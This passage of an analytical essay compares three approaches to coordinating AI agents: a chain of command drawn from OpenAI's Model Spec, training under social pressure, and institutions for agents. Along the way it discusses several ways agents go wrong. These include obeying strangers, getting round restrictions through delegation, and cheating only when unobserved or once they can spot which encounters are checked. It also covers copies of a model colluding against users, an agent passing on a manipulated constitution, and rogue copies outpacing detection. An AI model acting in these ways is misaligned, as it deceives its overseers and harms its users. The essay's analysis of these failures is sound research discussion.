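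In the 2026 revision, OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so Dana can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but cites an assessment from Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The revision also adds a root-level rule that the model must treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. Dana's agent therefore may not justify deleting the draft by assuming the folder is part of a simulation.

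OpenAI also added that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. If Omar's agent also runs on an OpenAI model and lacks permission to delete the draft, it should not ask Dana's agent to delete it. There are then two safeguards against the confused deputy problem, one on the agent that asks and one on the agent that has the permission, and either is enough to save the file.

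These cases are fairly easy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that several rules support at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The case would be harder if the draft contained customers' medical details, strangers were downloading it and Dana was asleep. Omar's agent would be right that the file should be removed, but it would still have no authority. Dana's agent might make the file private until she wakes up, if her instructions allow it. If they don't, keeping to the ranking will harm the customers. Supporters of hierarchy accept some harm of this kind because an agent that acts whenever a stranger describes an emergency is easy to deceive.

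### Passing authority to subagents

When a model directs subagents, the person's authority has to pass through the model to reach them. OpenAI offers developers a test version of a feature that lets a main agent start a tree of subagents, which coordinate by exchanging messages and waiting for one another. A subagent has to act on the main agent's assignment or nothing would get done. But the main agent has only the authority that its developer and user gave it, so it cannot authorise a subagent to do what it may not do itself. A subagent also gains no authority by reporting back, so if it returns its results with advice to delete an old folder, the main agent should treat that advice as a suggestion.

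In OpenAI's feature, the subagents share the main agent's model and available tools. This is convenient, but it goes against Reid and colleagues' advice to pass on only the permissions each subtask needs. If the main agent can delete files, so can a subagent assigned only to count them, and the only safeguard is the wording of its assignment.

Limits can also fail when an agent copies them instead of dividing them. In another example from the 2026 Model Spec, before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline. It may not exceed these limits even if doing so would serve the user. Suppose the main agent gives flights to one subagent and hotels to another, and tells both that the limit is $4,000. Each stays within its limit by spending $2,500, but the trip costs $5,000. To respect the user's limit, the main agent has to split the budget or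 approve every payment itself.

### How often models follow the ranking

A ranking helps only to the extent that models follow it. In March, Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI published tests of how well the company's models comply with the Model Spec. The tests cover the whole document, including its guidance on honesty, tone and sensitive topics, so a good overall score would not show that a model follows the chain of command.

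OpenAI is also testing its own models against its own Model Spec. When it revised the spec in October, it acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect it, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports.

Small failure rates matter more as the chain grows. If each agent passes on an instruction and its limits correctly with probability *p*, and the agents' errors are independent, the chance that *n* agents in a row all get it right is

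*p*ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.9, a figure chosen only for illustration, this gives 59% for five agents and 35% for ten. For an instruction to pass through ten agents intact 90% of the time, each agent would have to be right about 99% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent. If all five copies always failed on the same instructions, the whole chain would work 90% of the time, but no agent further down would catch an error made at the top.

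Another difficulty is that each added rank can conflict with every existing one. OpenAI's five levels and its bottom category form 15 pairs that can conflict. A large company might want to add its own policy, a department, a manager and an orchestrator, which would make ten ranks and 45 pairs. A model also has to recognise each rank from the text and labels it receives. We can't infer from a model's compliance with a fixed set of levels how fast its performance would fall as a company added more. It would be useful to give the same models the same conflicts with three, six and twelve ranks and compare their error rates.

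The working agents in *Agents of Chaos* had clearly named owners and still obeyed strangers. They ran on older models, but several of their failures happened because they couldn't identify who was speaking. Better training may not fix that if the software doesn't provide the speaker's identity.

Developers can avoid some of this by enforcing the ranking outside the model. Reid and colleagues describe the harness, the software that runs an agent's loop and turns its output into actions. The harness can include checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. If the file store blocks every deletion until Dana clicks a button, her draft is safe even if her agent misreads the message. Approving deletions takes Dana's time, so a company would probably reserve such checkpoints for actions it can't undo and still depend on the model for everything else.

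### Groups with and without a leader

Supporters of hierarchy also expect it to make groups of agents more productive. Anthropic's game-building experiment tested this directly, though the test was flawed. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game that runs in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents in a swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic ran the experiment with five models: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

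It also tried three prompts. The basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. The second specified which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third named one agent as CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The prompt made little difference. Under all three, the games ran too fast or too slowly for a human player, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn.

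The model mattered much more. Anthropic measured what fraction of pull requests, which are proposals to add code to the shared version, the agents merged. The fraction fell as swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 swarm opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 swarm opened 980, but they closed few of them. Many proposals conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

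Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because their agents mostly worked on separate files. To measure this, Anthropic calculated the share of each file that other agents had written, so an agent that wrote 90 lines of a 100-line file scores 0.1 for that file. Anthropic then averaged these scores over all the files an agent had worked on, giving more weight to those where it had written more. The typical Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview agent scored low because it had written almost all of the code in its files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a relatively high degree of code sharing.

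Leaders might still help agents despite this result. Anthropic's published figures for merging and code sharing average over the three prompts, so a CEO could have improved coordination without the figures showing it. The CEO's position was also weak. With 80 agents, it had 79 others to direct, and Anthropic mentions no special control over the repository, so an agent may have lost nothing by ignoring its assignment. A human manager with 79 direct reports and no power to reject their work would probably struggle too.

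Anthropic makes a broader point that counts against copying human management. People spend a lot of time in meetings before they start work, because doing the wrong work takes more effort than talking. For agents, passing on the context of a task takes about as much computation as acting on it. A leader that briefs 79 agents in detail may therefore use much of the computation that the swarm could have used to play the game. Agents can also change roles at will, so a company has less reason to give them permanent places in a hierarchy.

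The bug-finding comparison is also relevant to central direction, because the group of 45 agents chose where to look, while the separate agents had fixed places to search. A planner who doesn't know where the flaws are may send agents to the wrong places, and the agents doing the search can correct this.

But the group's lead over the separate agents, 266 flaws to 21, reflected a wider search and about four times the computation. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the separate agents found. With Opus 4.8, the group found just 41 flaws. The group also had some hierarchy, because Anthropic added a separate arbiter agent with the final say on whether a reported flaw was real and new.

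That arrangement may be a better model for hierarchy among agents than the CEO. The agents chose their own work, and one agent with limited authority settled a question on which the group needed a single answer. The results from *Worse Together* fit this reading. A leader helped when agents had to divide a budget, while making agents read their messages first helped with food orders. Having a manager did not help the consulting teams that Shen and colleagues studied, where the problem was that nobody looked at the plan as a whole.

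### Where another company's agents begin

The main objection to the chain of command is that it ends at the edge of each organisation. Dana can decide whose instructions her agent follows, but she has no say over Omar's. If Dana wants to keep the draft and Omar wants to delete it, their agents may undo each other's work even when both follow their rankings perfectly and every action can be traced to a person. Better compliance can prolong the conflict, since neither agent will give way without permission.

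Supporters can reply that companies have long dealt with this by contract. Dana's company and Omar's could agree that Omar's side decides about drafts it wrote and Dana's side about everything else in the folder, and name a person to settle disputes. Each company would then write the agreement into its own agent's instructions. In OpenAI's scheme, this is ordinary delegation. A message from Omar's agent about one of his drafts would have authority over Dana's agent because Dana's company had delegated that authority, so nobody would need to create a rank above both companies.

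This is a good answer for companies that deal with each other regularly, and it also works for larger groups if they adopt common terms. Twenty companies would need 190 contracts if every pair signed a separate agreement, but they wouldn't need those contracts under the common rules of a federated marketplace.

But the contract binds the companies more firmly than it binds their agents. Under OpenAI's ranking, a later instruction from the developer replaces an earlier one. If Dana's company changes its mind and tells its agent to ignore Omar's requests, the agent should ordinarily obey despite the contract. Omar's company can complain or sue, but its agent has no rank that Dana's agent recognises. Reid and colleagues do not consider cases where a human principal breaks the agreed rules, yet a joint chain of command depends on principals keeping them. A marketplace could remove this weakness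 by controlling the folder and refusing any deletion that breaks the agreement.

Contracts also require the parties to know about each other beforehand, so they can't help two agents that meet for the first time on the open internet. The chain of command still lets each agent safely ignore the other's orders, but it doesn't help them decide which should use a shared server first.

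## Second view: train agents under social pressure

Two agents that meet for the first time and need the same server can avoid conflict if both have learned the same habit, such as letting whoever came first finish. People do this in queues and on narrow bridges without asking who is in charge. Supporters of social pressure want developers to train such habits into AI agents so that they follow them even in encounters that no contract or ranking covers.

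The idea comes from the study of evolution. Many species cooperate, and humans do so even with strangers, although helping others puts the helper at a disadvantage and selfish animals should therefore outcompete helpful ones. Biologists and economists have worked out several conditions under which cooperating benefits the individual. These conditions are a guide to what a training environment would have to contain.

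### When cooperation pays

Suppose two agents exchange data every day, and each can send either good data or junk. If both send good data, each gains 3, and if both send junk, each gains 1. If one sends junk and the other sends good data, the one that sends junk gains 5 and the other gains 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because on any single day an agent gains more by sending junk, whatever the other agent does.

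Repetition can change that. Suppose each agent sends good data until the other sends junk, and from then on sends only junk. Let δ be how much the next day counts compared with today, which one can read as the chance that the two will meet again. An agent that always sends good data earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3 / (1 − δ). An agent that cheats today earns 5 now and 1 on every later day, or 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

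3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

The next round must therefore count for at least half as much as this one. If the chance of another meeting is 90%, honesty earns 30 and cheating 14, but at 20% honesty earns 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. If both agents expect junk, neither gains by being the first to send good data. The agents in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on betrayal. Permanent punishment also means that a single accident ends cooperation. If each agent sends junk by accident on 1% of days, cooperation lasts only about 50 days on average. Agents that forgive an occasional lapse avoid this, but they also let others cheat occasionally without being punished.

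Deployed agents would also meet partners not trained this way. Suppose a share *x* of all partners punish cheats as described and the rest always send junk. An agent that follows the rule loses 1 to each cheat, on the first day only, and gains from every long partnership with another rule-follower. With a 90% chance of meeting again, following the rule is worthwhile once *x* exceeds 1/17 (about 6%). With a 60% chance, *x* must exceed one half. A developer could therefore introduce rule-following agents into a market with many cheats without much harm to its customers, as long as dealings usually last.

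Many agents will meet only once, so other agents have to hear how they behaved. Suppose an agent can help a stranger at a cost of 1, and the help is worth 3 to the stranger. Later a third agent has the chance to help the first, and does so unless it knows that the first agent refused to help before. Let *q* be the chance that it knows. An agent that helps pays 1 and receives 3, so it gains 2. An agent that refuses pays nothing but receives 3 only if its record is unknown, so it expects 3(1 − *q*). Helping pays if

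2 > 3(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > 1/3.

In general, helping beats refusing only if *q*, the share of partners who know an agent's record, exceeds the cost of helping divided by the benefit. If half of all partners know the record, a helper gains 2 and a refuser 1.5. If only a fifth know it, the helper still gains 2, but the refuser gains 2.4. An agent that can start afresh as a new copy may push *q* that low.

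Relatives help each other for a different reason. A gene that makes an animal help its sister can spread because the sister may carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, states that natural selection favours such help when

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *r* is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8. At a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, selection favours helping a sister but not a cousin.

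Copies of one AI model look like very close relatives. If a developer kept or discarded a model according to the total score of all its copies, *r* would effectively be 1, and the copies would learn to help each other whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost, perhaps in ways that harmed their users. But being copies is not enough by itself, since the agents that betrayed each other in Anthropic's test were copies too. Presumably their training had never rewarded them for one another's success.

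Groups also keep order by punishing offenders, but someone has to do the work. If blocking a dishonest agent takes an hour and protects a hundred others, each of the hundred would rather leave it to someone else. Punishment is easier to sustain when it takes little effort, as when traders stop dealing with the offender, or when members think badly of those who let offences pass.

A costly signal can help when a newcomer has no record. Suppose a group of traders accepts newcomers only after they do unpaid work worth 6. A newcomer that stays and gains 3 a day recovers this in two days, while one that cheats once for 5 and leaves loses 1. The work is evidence that a newcomer means to stay, because only an agent that does has a reason to do it.

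Humans pass on such habits through teaching and imitation as well as genes, so a useful rule can spread within one generation. Groups with better rules may also outlast others. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) cites the cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, among others, for the view that the civilisations that flourished had restrained their internal conflicts while making use of their members' differences.

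### What current training leaves out

Language models have read about all of this, but few have lost a partner because they cheated. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay for the research lab Softmax, illustrates the difference with a poll that spread on Twitter. Everybody presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Anyone who presses red survives, but if 45 of 100 people press blue, all 45 die. Red saves everyone only if all 100 choose it.

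Models often leaned towards blue when they answered quickly. When they reasoned at length, they more often chose red, on the grounds that red is never worse for whoever presses it. Agarwal cautions that small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

Agarwal's explanation is based on how developers train models. When a model answers quickly, it repeats cooperative habits it learned from human writing and from raters who preferred helpful replies. It learns to reason at length through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) on math and coding problems, where it succeeds by stripping away the context and finding the best move. Neither kind of training teaches it to predict what a population of other reasoners will do, which is the most important skill in the poll.

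Agarwal proposes adding a third kind of training, "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution". Models became far more reliable at programming once developers trained them in environments that ran their code and reported whether it worked. Agarwal expects models to improve similarly at bargaining, managing reputation and repairing trust if they practise these skills where they have real consequences.

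One weakness of the analogy with code is that a developer can write tests in advance that a program either passes or fails, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an agent treated its partner well. If the reward is the agent's score in a game, the agent will learn whatever wins. Agarwal wants to reward agents that find "cooperative equilibria that survive contact with incentives", but someone still has to decide which arrangements qualify and whose interests count.

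### Organic alignment

Softmax, headed by Emmett Shear, has built its whole research programme on this view. Shear co-founded the streaming company Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. The Complex Systems podcast episode *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* summarises his aim as building AI systems that care about their local communities instead of following rigid rules.

Softmax's *Align to flourish* treats alignment between individuals as sharing fundamental goals. Organic alignment occurs when individuals who depend on one another adopt a common goal, the flourishing of the group. The main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do very different things from day to day but share the deeper goal of keeping the organism healthy. Together they make up a new individual. Softmax thinks that packs, families, guilds and nations form in a similar way.

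Softmax plans to start with small groups of agents in simple game-like worlds, where all the agents learn their roles at the same time. If the agents learn to align there, each group would act as a single larger agent and learn to align with other groups. Softmax would repeat this at larger scales until the agents could align with people in the same way. It also wants a mathematical theory of the process, because it believes intuition won't be enough at larger scales.

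Softmax argues that control from above stops working once the person or the rules at the top are wrong, and that a smarter subordinate is more likely to know better. Hierarchical alignment would therefore get worse as systems grow stronger and need it more. Softmax expects organic alignment to improve with intelligence, because a smarter agent is better at working out how to fit in with others.

Obedience to a mistaken superior can do great harm, but this argument is not enough to support Softmax's view. A smart agent may know more chemistry than its superior and still be wrong about what its user wants. Intelligence could also help an agent deceive a group of equals, not just a boss.

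The comparison with the body is also weaker evidence than it looks. Evolution cannot plan a design and impose it from above, so a designer can learn little from the fact that it never did. And nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, which by Hamilton's rule gives them little reason to compete, whereas an AI agent shares no genes with the people around it.

Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail. He said in a Twitter exchange that its failures look like cancer, while those of hierarchical alignment look like coups. In a coup, a subordinate takes over a system that relied on its obedience, and one failure can be enough to lose the whole system. Cancer starts when one member stops serving the group, and the other members may contain it. Shear says the drawback of organic alignment is that every agent has to align itself continually and can make a mistake at any step.

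His critic asked whether this depends on attackers not having too large an advantage over defenders. Shear answered that a body needs both cells that generally try to stay aligned and are good at it, and an immune system for when they fail. He added that an AI that tried to take over everything would already have turned cancerous. The critic replied that if attack is much easier than defence, the immune system gives a false sense of security.

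Simple arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose the copies of a rogue agent multiply by *g* every hour, and the group finds and removes a share *d* of them in the same hour. The number of rogue copies falls only if *g*(1 − *d*) is less than 1, so *d* must exceed 1 − 1/*g*. If the copies double every hour, the group has to catch more than half of them each hour. If they multiply tenfold, it has to catch more than 90%. Whether a group could do that depends at least as much on its security software and on who controls the computers as on how well its members get along.

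It is also unclear who would belong to the group. A commenter on *alignment first intelligence later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, worries that organically aligned AI systems could come to see people as parasites on the group. Agarwal concedes that cooperative groups have a bad record of treating outsiders. Humans cooperate better than any other animal, yet their societies produced mass slavery and factory farming.

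Softmax now runs its training worlds, which it calls coworlds, as a public platform. Each coworld is a game packaged so that the platform can host it and score it in leagues. A person and a coding agent write a player together, watch how it does against others, change one thing and try again. Visitors can watch the matches on Softmax's *Observatory* page, which lists 44 coworlds. In one of them, Paintbot, two teams try to capture each other's heart-shaped flag. Each team has eight bots, four run by one entrant's program and four by another's, so each program has to coordinate by "shouts" with allies it does not control. In another version, four teams compete, and the winner gains four points while each loser loses one.

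Peer agents struggle to work with allies they don't control, so practicing this is good for them. But Paintbot rewards cooperation within a team as a means of beating the other team, so an agent could learn loyalty to its own side without learning to treat strangers decently. The underlying model may also stay the same, because Softmax lets entrants improve a player's instructions, memory system or code instead of training their own model. An unchanged model is no more cooperative when someone uses it for other work. Softmax says the skills agents earn in its games, such as cooperation and negotiation, carry over into the real world, but only tests outside the games could confirm this.

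Shear and his colleague David Bloomin returned to the broader argument in October 2026 with two essays. Softmax's *Essays and research* introduces *Origins of Trust* with the premises that every alignment plan ends with AI systems people trust and that there are two theories of where that trust comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches, including each one's funders and greatest weakness.

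### Rules that nobody programmed

Experiments have confirmed one part of this view, that agents under social pressure can develop rules nobody gave them. The earlier experiments used small neural networks that learned only one game, from scratch. In one experiment, agents learned to take turns cleaning a shared river, although they could have divided it into territories instead. Human players also settled on taking turns.

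In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied why societies have "silly rules", which seem to serve no purpose, such as the rule that men wear trousers and not skirts. Their agents, developed at Google DeepMind, had to learn both to follow rules and to enforce them on others. Adding a silly rule could leave the whole population better off.

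The reason is practice. Suppose a group has one important rule, and members break it once in a thousand encounters. They rarely see a violation, so they are slow to learn how to respond to one. If the group also has a pointless rule that members break 50 times in a thousand encounters, they get 51 chances to practise enforcement instead of one, and they become better at enforcing the important rule too. (The figures are only an illustration.)

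This result supports Anthropic's distinction between knowing a norm and being disposed to act on it, since agents in Koster and colleagues' simulation needed training to learn the skill of responding to violations. The result should also worry developers, because agents that become good at enforcing rules enforce pointless ones along with useful ones.

Rachum and colleagues found that agents can invent a chain of command. They used the game of Chicken, which resembles the contest for a shared server. Each of two agents either takes the server or yields it. If one takes it and the other yields, the taker gets 5 and the other gets −2. If both yield, both get 0, and if both try to take it, both get −10. Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate groups of six agents on this game, pairing the agents at random in each round. Each agent received only a number that identified its opponent.

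The agents almost always developed a pecking order. Within each pair, one agent learned to take and the other to yield, and in most groups these relationships formed a ranking. Subordinates did better by yielding, because the payoffs make grabbing the server a mistake if the opponent grabs it in more than 5 out of 13 games (about 38%), and a dominant agent grabbed it nearly every time. By taking so consistently, a dominant agent also punished any subordinate that rebelled, without having to decide to. Rachum and colleagues, citing the political scientist Robert Axelrod, describe every agent except the lowest-ranked as an independent enforcer of the hierarchy.

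Social pressure gave the groups a hierarchy but had almost no influence on which agent came out on top or how the others ranked. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, and 300 random draws from the 720 possible rankings of six agents would produce about 245 different ones. Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a loop, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

The order was also unfair. In a strict ranking, the top agent gets 5 in every game and the bottom agent gets −2. If the agents all behaved alike and couldn't tell each other apart, the stable outcome would be for each to grab the server in 38% of games, with an average payoff of about −0.8. The ranking leaves five of the six agents better off than that and the last one worse off. If each agent worked for a different customer, the customer with the bottom agent would have paid for one that always gives way.

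Rachum and colleagues also tested whether newcomers would pick up an existing order. They moved some agents from a settled group into a new group of untrained ones and let the untrained agents learn. Two experienced agents were enough for four newcomers to reproduce the old order among themselves with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% by chance. Presumably a newcomer that keeps losing to the experienced agents becomes more cautious with everyone. A custom, good or bad, can thus continue after the agents that started it are gone.

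These two studies are now of historical interest because their agents had no language and no knowledge of people. A network that sees only an opponent's number can't promise anything or lie about its past. In 2024, Rachum and colleagues suggested that others try the idea with language models. Some researchers have since studied whether one well-behaved model can improve others without special training.

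In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues had a frontier model produce examples of cooperative play in the Red-Black Game, a dilemma in which a group talks openly before its members choose. They then trained one "seed" agent on these examples and placed it among untrained agents. In scenarios the seed had not seen in training, the cooperation rate rose from 26% to 62% with one seed and to 96% with five.

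They also moved the seeds, without further training, into Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and negotiate in pairs. There 91.5% of trades succeeded, compared with 21.6% for untrained agents. The seeds also did better than Gemini 3 Pro prompted to behave similarly. To shift a group, seeds had to make up 20% of it where everyone heard every message, and about 50% where agents talked in pairs.

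This is the most encouraging result so far because the effect carried over from one game to a rather different one. But it supports something slightly different from social pressure, since the seed learned by copying good examples and no partner ever punished it. The other agents received no training, so any change in them came from the conversation, and they might be as uncooperative as before in a new conversation without a seed. Agents can also spread bad rules this way. In *Agents of Chaos*, Ash passed a researcher's manipulated "constitution" on to another agent without being asked.

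The 50% threshold matters for the open internet, where agents mostly deal with one counterparty at a time. A developer with a tenth of the market could not supply enough seeds to shift behavior there, and would need competitors to train their agents the same way.

### Habit or calculation

For this training to help outside a game, agents have to behave well in situations that look nothing like it. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of AI alignment because machines can fail to carry the values they learned in training into new situations.

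Social pressure has a similar problem, which follows from the condition for reputation. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other party's by 3. One agent always helps. A second agent helps only when it estimates the chance that others will find out at more than one third. If its estimate stays above one third throughout training, the two agents behave the same way and earn the same rewards, so training cannot select for the first. Their behavior differs only later, when a stranger asks for help in private and nobody else will find out.

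Trainers can respond by secretly checking some of the encounters that look private to the agent. If they check 5% of these, and penalise an agent that refused to help by more than 20 times what it would have lost by helping, even a calculating agent does better to help every time. But if the agent learns to recognise which encounters are checked, it can go back to behaving badly in the rest.

People face the same temptation but often behave well in private. One explanation is that it is risky to cheat only when you think no one is watching. Suppose an agent gains 1 by cheating unseen but loses 50 in future dealings if someone sees it. If the agent wrongly believes it is unseen with probability *e*, cheating is worthwhile only when 1 − *e* exceeds 50*e*, so *e* must be below about 2%. An agent that misjudges more often than that does better with a habit of honesty. Training agents in long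 relationships, where they can't be sure their actions are private, could produce such a habit for the same reason.

This is a good argument that social training can create a real disposition, but it gets weaker as models improve. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes about who is watching, and once its error rate drops below 2%, selective cheating beats the habit. Trainers could make partnerships longer so that an exposed agent loses more. If it loses 1,000 instead of 50, cheating wins only when the error rate is below 0.1%. But Softmax's claim that smarter agents align themselves better holds only if intelligence helps an agent maintain relationships more than it helps the agent notice which ones don't matter. Agarwal also acknowledges that agents living among many others might learn to conceal their motives faster, in a kind of arms race.

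Supporters of social pressure reply that a language model has already absorbed many honest and loyal characters from human writing before this training starts. When it is rewarded for keeping a promise, becoming a little more like those characters may be an easier change than learning to estimate the odds of getting caught. The results for the seeds in *Alignment Propagation* are consistent with this, since training them on one game changed how they behaved in another. Agarwal's poll is weak evidence against it, because the models gave cooperative answers less often when they had more time to think.

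The closest Rachum and colleagues came to the question was an experiment that hid opponents' identities. They replaced the opponent's number with a random one in a share of rounds that ranged from none to all, and the less reliably agents could recognise each other, the weaker their hierarchies became. Orderly conduct therefore depended on recognition, but these agents learned with the noise from the start, so the experiment does not show whether a habit would survive if recognition disappeared after training.

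A developer could test this on language models by training two copies of one model on the same games, one with partners that remember how it treated them and the other with partners that forget. Both copies would then do ordinary office work that involves strangers' agents. In some tasks they would have good reason to expect that they will meet the same agent again and that someone keeps a log, and in others they would have good reason to expect neither. If the first copy is more honest than the second only when it expects another meeting or a log, it has learned to calculate whether honesty benefits it. If it is also more honest when it expects neither, the training has given it something closer to an honest disposition.

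## Third view: build institutions for agents

Supporters of institutions could accept either result of that test. If the trained agent is honest only when it expects to meet the same party again or to have its actions logged, they would arrange more repeat meetings and more logging. They want rules that make decent behaviour worthwhile even for an agent with no decent habits.

Human institutions such as courts, markets and peer review already change what people gain or lose by what they say. As Anthropic points out, they don't make anyone a better judge of the truth. The seller of a car with a bad gearbox knows more about it than the buyer, who can't close that gap by thinking harder. But if the buyer can sue over a hidden fault, or the seller is a dealer who depends on recommendations, hiding the fault may cost more than admitting it. The buyer can then believe the seller without knowing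 anything about gearboxes.

Agents mostly lack these protections. According to Anthropic, an agent that starts trading has no good name at stake, cannot take a dispute to court and works with nobody who will remember how it behaved. In the hidden-profile task, the group could not check a fact that only one agent knew. If that agent would lose its right to trade for making a false claim, the others would have a reason to believe what it told them.

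Institutions can also catch harm that no single participant causes. Tennenholtz and Madmon, in *Artificial Social Intelligence*, discuss research by Gradwohl and colleagues on lenders that each treat two groups of creditworthy borrowers equally. Suppose two lenders each approve half of the creditworthy applicants in both groups. In the first group, their decisions are unrelated, so 75% of applicants get at least one offer. In the second, both lenders rely on the same credit file and approve the same people, so only 50% get one. Neither lender could discover this market-wide unfairness from its own records, but a regulator with both sets of decisions could.

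### Knowing what others will punish

Penalties can only guide an agent that notices them. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield calls the necessary skill normative competence. A Knight First Amendment Institute essay that builds on her work defines it as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviour and adjust future actions.

Suppose a shop's agent changes its prices, its delivery promises and its use of customer data in the same week, and orders fall by a tenth. The agent has to recognise that the fall is a response to something it did rather than ordinary variation, then work out which change caused it and reverse only that one. If an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it, even a very capable agent will have to break some rules and suffer the consequences.

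The essay therefore pairs normative competence with classification institutions, which announce what conduct is acceptable. The idea comes from a model that Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published in 2012. In the model, ordinary members of a group voluntarily punish offenders, for example by refusing to trade with them. The difficulty is getting them to punish the same conduct. If half the traders in a market shun anyone who resells customer data and the other half shun anyone who refuses to share it, every trader loses half its partners whatever it does.

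A single shared classification solves this problem, even if the body that issues it has no police force. The classification must be clear, stable, general and neutral, or the members won't rely on it when they decide whom to punish.

The essay proposes Model Specification Institutions for agents. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write down what a community expects of agents. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who takes part. The institutions would also publish judged examples for training and run or support a service that agents could query during a task.

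In one of the essay's cases, an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer by price, quality and reliability. A local politician writes to urge the retailer to drop a supplier who allegedly opposed the politician's re-election. A chain of command establishes that the politician can't give the agent orders, but not whether the agent should take the allegation into account. If the retailers' trade association had adopted a rule against yielding to political pressure, the agent could apply it. If the politician alleged unfair labour practices instead, the agent would need to know whether a court had confirmed them, and a state service could tell it. The retailer couldn't have covered all such cases in its instructions, because nobody can list them in advance.

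The essay also argues that agents should take part in enforcement, for instance by refusing to deal with a business that ignores court orders. Otherwise, a business that loses human customers by breaking the law could replace them with agents that will deal with it anyway.

But an agent that predicts punishment well can also tell when it won't be punished. The essay therefore also requires normative compliance, which means following the community's rules even when a violation would probably go unpunished. It measures compliance by how many more punishable acts an agent commits than one that follows the rules. Institutions can't penalise acts they don't detect, so penalties alone may not produce compliance. Supporters of institutions then need agents to have the kind of disposition that supporters of social pressure hope to train.

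### Buying a translation from a stranger

Suppose Inês publishes gardening books in Lisbon and wants one translated into Korean. An agent run by a firm in Seoul, which she has never heard of, offers translations for $400. The two companies have no contract and share no marketplace, so they would have to rely on polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies each do part of the governing.

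The first body is an identity issuer. Before the two agents meet, it checks the Seoul firm's papers and signs a digital certificate that links the firm's name to a public key. The firm's agent holds the matching private key. Certificate authorities already do this for websites.

Next, Inês's agent has to find the Seoul agent. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five ways to make agents discoverable. They include Agent Cards, in which an agent's operator publishes a description of what it can do, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a directory for companies. The index from MIT's Project NANDA adds facts about an agent that other parties can verify cryptographically. Without such verification, Inês's agent should treat "fluent in botanical Korean" as the seller's advertising.

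To verify that it has reached the right agent, Inês's agent sends a random number, which the Seoul agent signs with the secret key. Inês's agent checks the signature against the certificate, and should also check that the certificate is still valid. *AgentHub* (2025) argues that registries need to show whether an agent is active, retired or revoked, with dates and reasons, and warns that one agent may appear in several repositories with no indication of which copy is authoritative. The signature proves only that the other side has the key. Ruan's *Governance by Design* (2026) reports that a breach at Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million access tokens. A thief with a token can pose as the agent it belongs to.

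Inês's agent then looks up the Seoul firm in a shared reputation pool. The pool's operator has to decide how long to keep complaints. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a trade-off between blacklisting offenders and deleting their histories. If the operator keeps every complaint, a firm that botched one job with a model it has since replaced may never get another customer. But if the operator deletes complaints after a month, a cheat can wait that long and return with a clean record.

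The record looks good, so the agents agree on a price. They can pay each other through x402, a protocol for small payments between agents, which Coinbase, Google, Visa and others support. Inês's agent pays the $400 to a third party that holds it until the job is done.

The translation arrives without the chapter on poisonous plants. The Seoul agent replies that the file it received didn't contain that chapter. An arbitrator both sides accepted beforehand could settle the dispute by comparing the signed messages and files. Without one, Inês could go to court or complain to whoever handled the payment, but a lawsuit in Korea would cost far more than $400.

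If the arbitrator awards her $100, the payment holder returns it and the reputation pool records the ruling. If the firm refuses to cooperate, the identity issuer suspends the certificate. Each of these bodies can only withhold something the firm wants. It can't force the firm to finish the book, and it has no authority over the other bodies.

Another open question is who should bear the penalty. *Positive Alignment* contrasts a model in which developers or owners are strictly liable for what their agents do with one in which agents have legal standing and may own resources. The Seoul firm pays under the first model, while under the second the agent could pay from its own deposit, which helps Inês only if the deposit is large enough.

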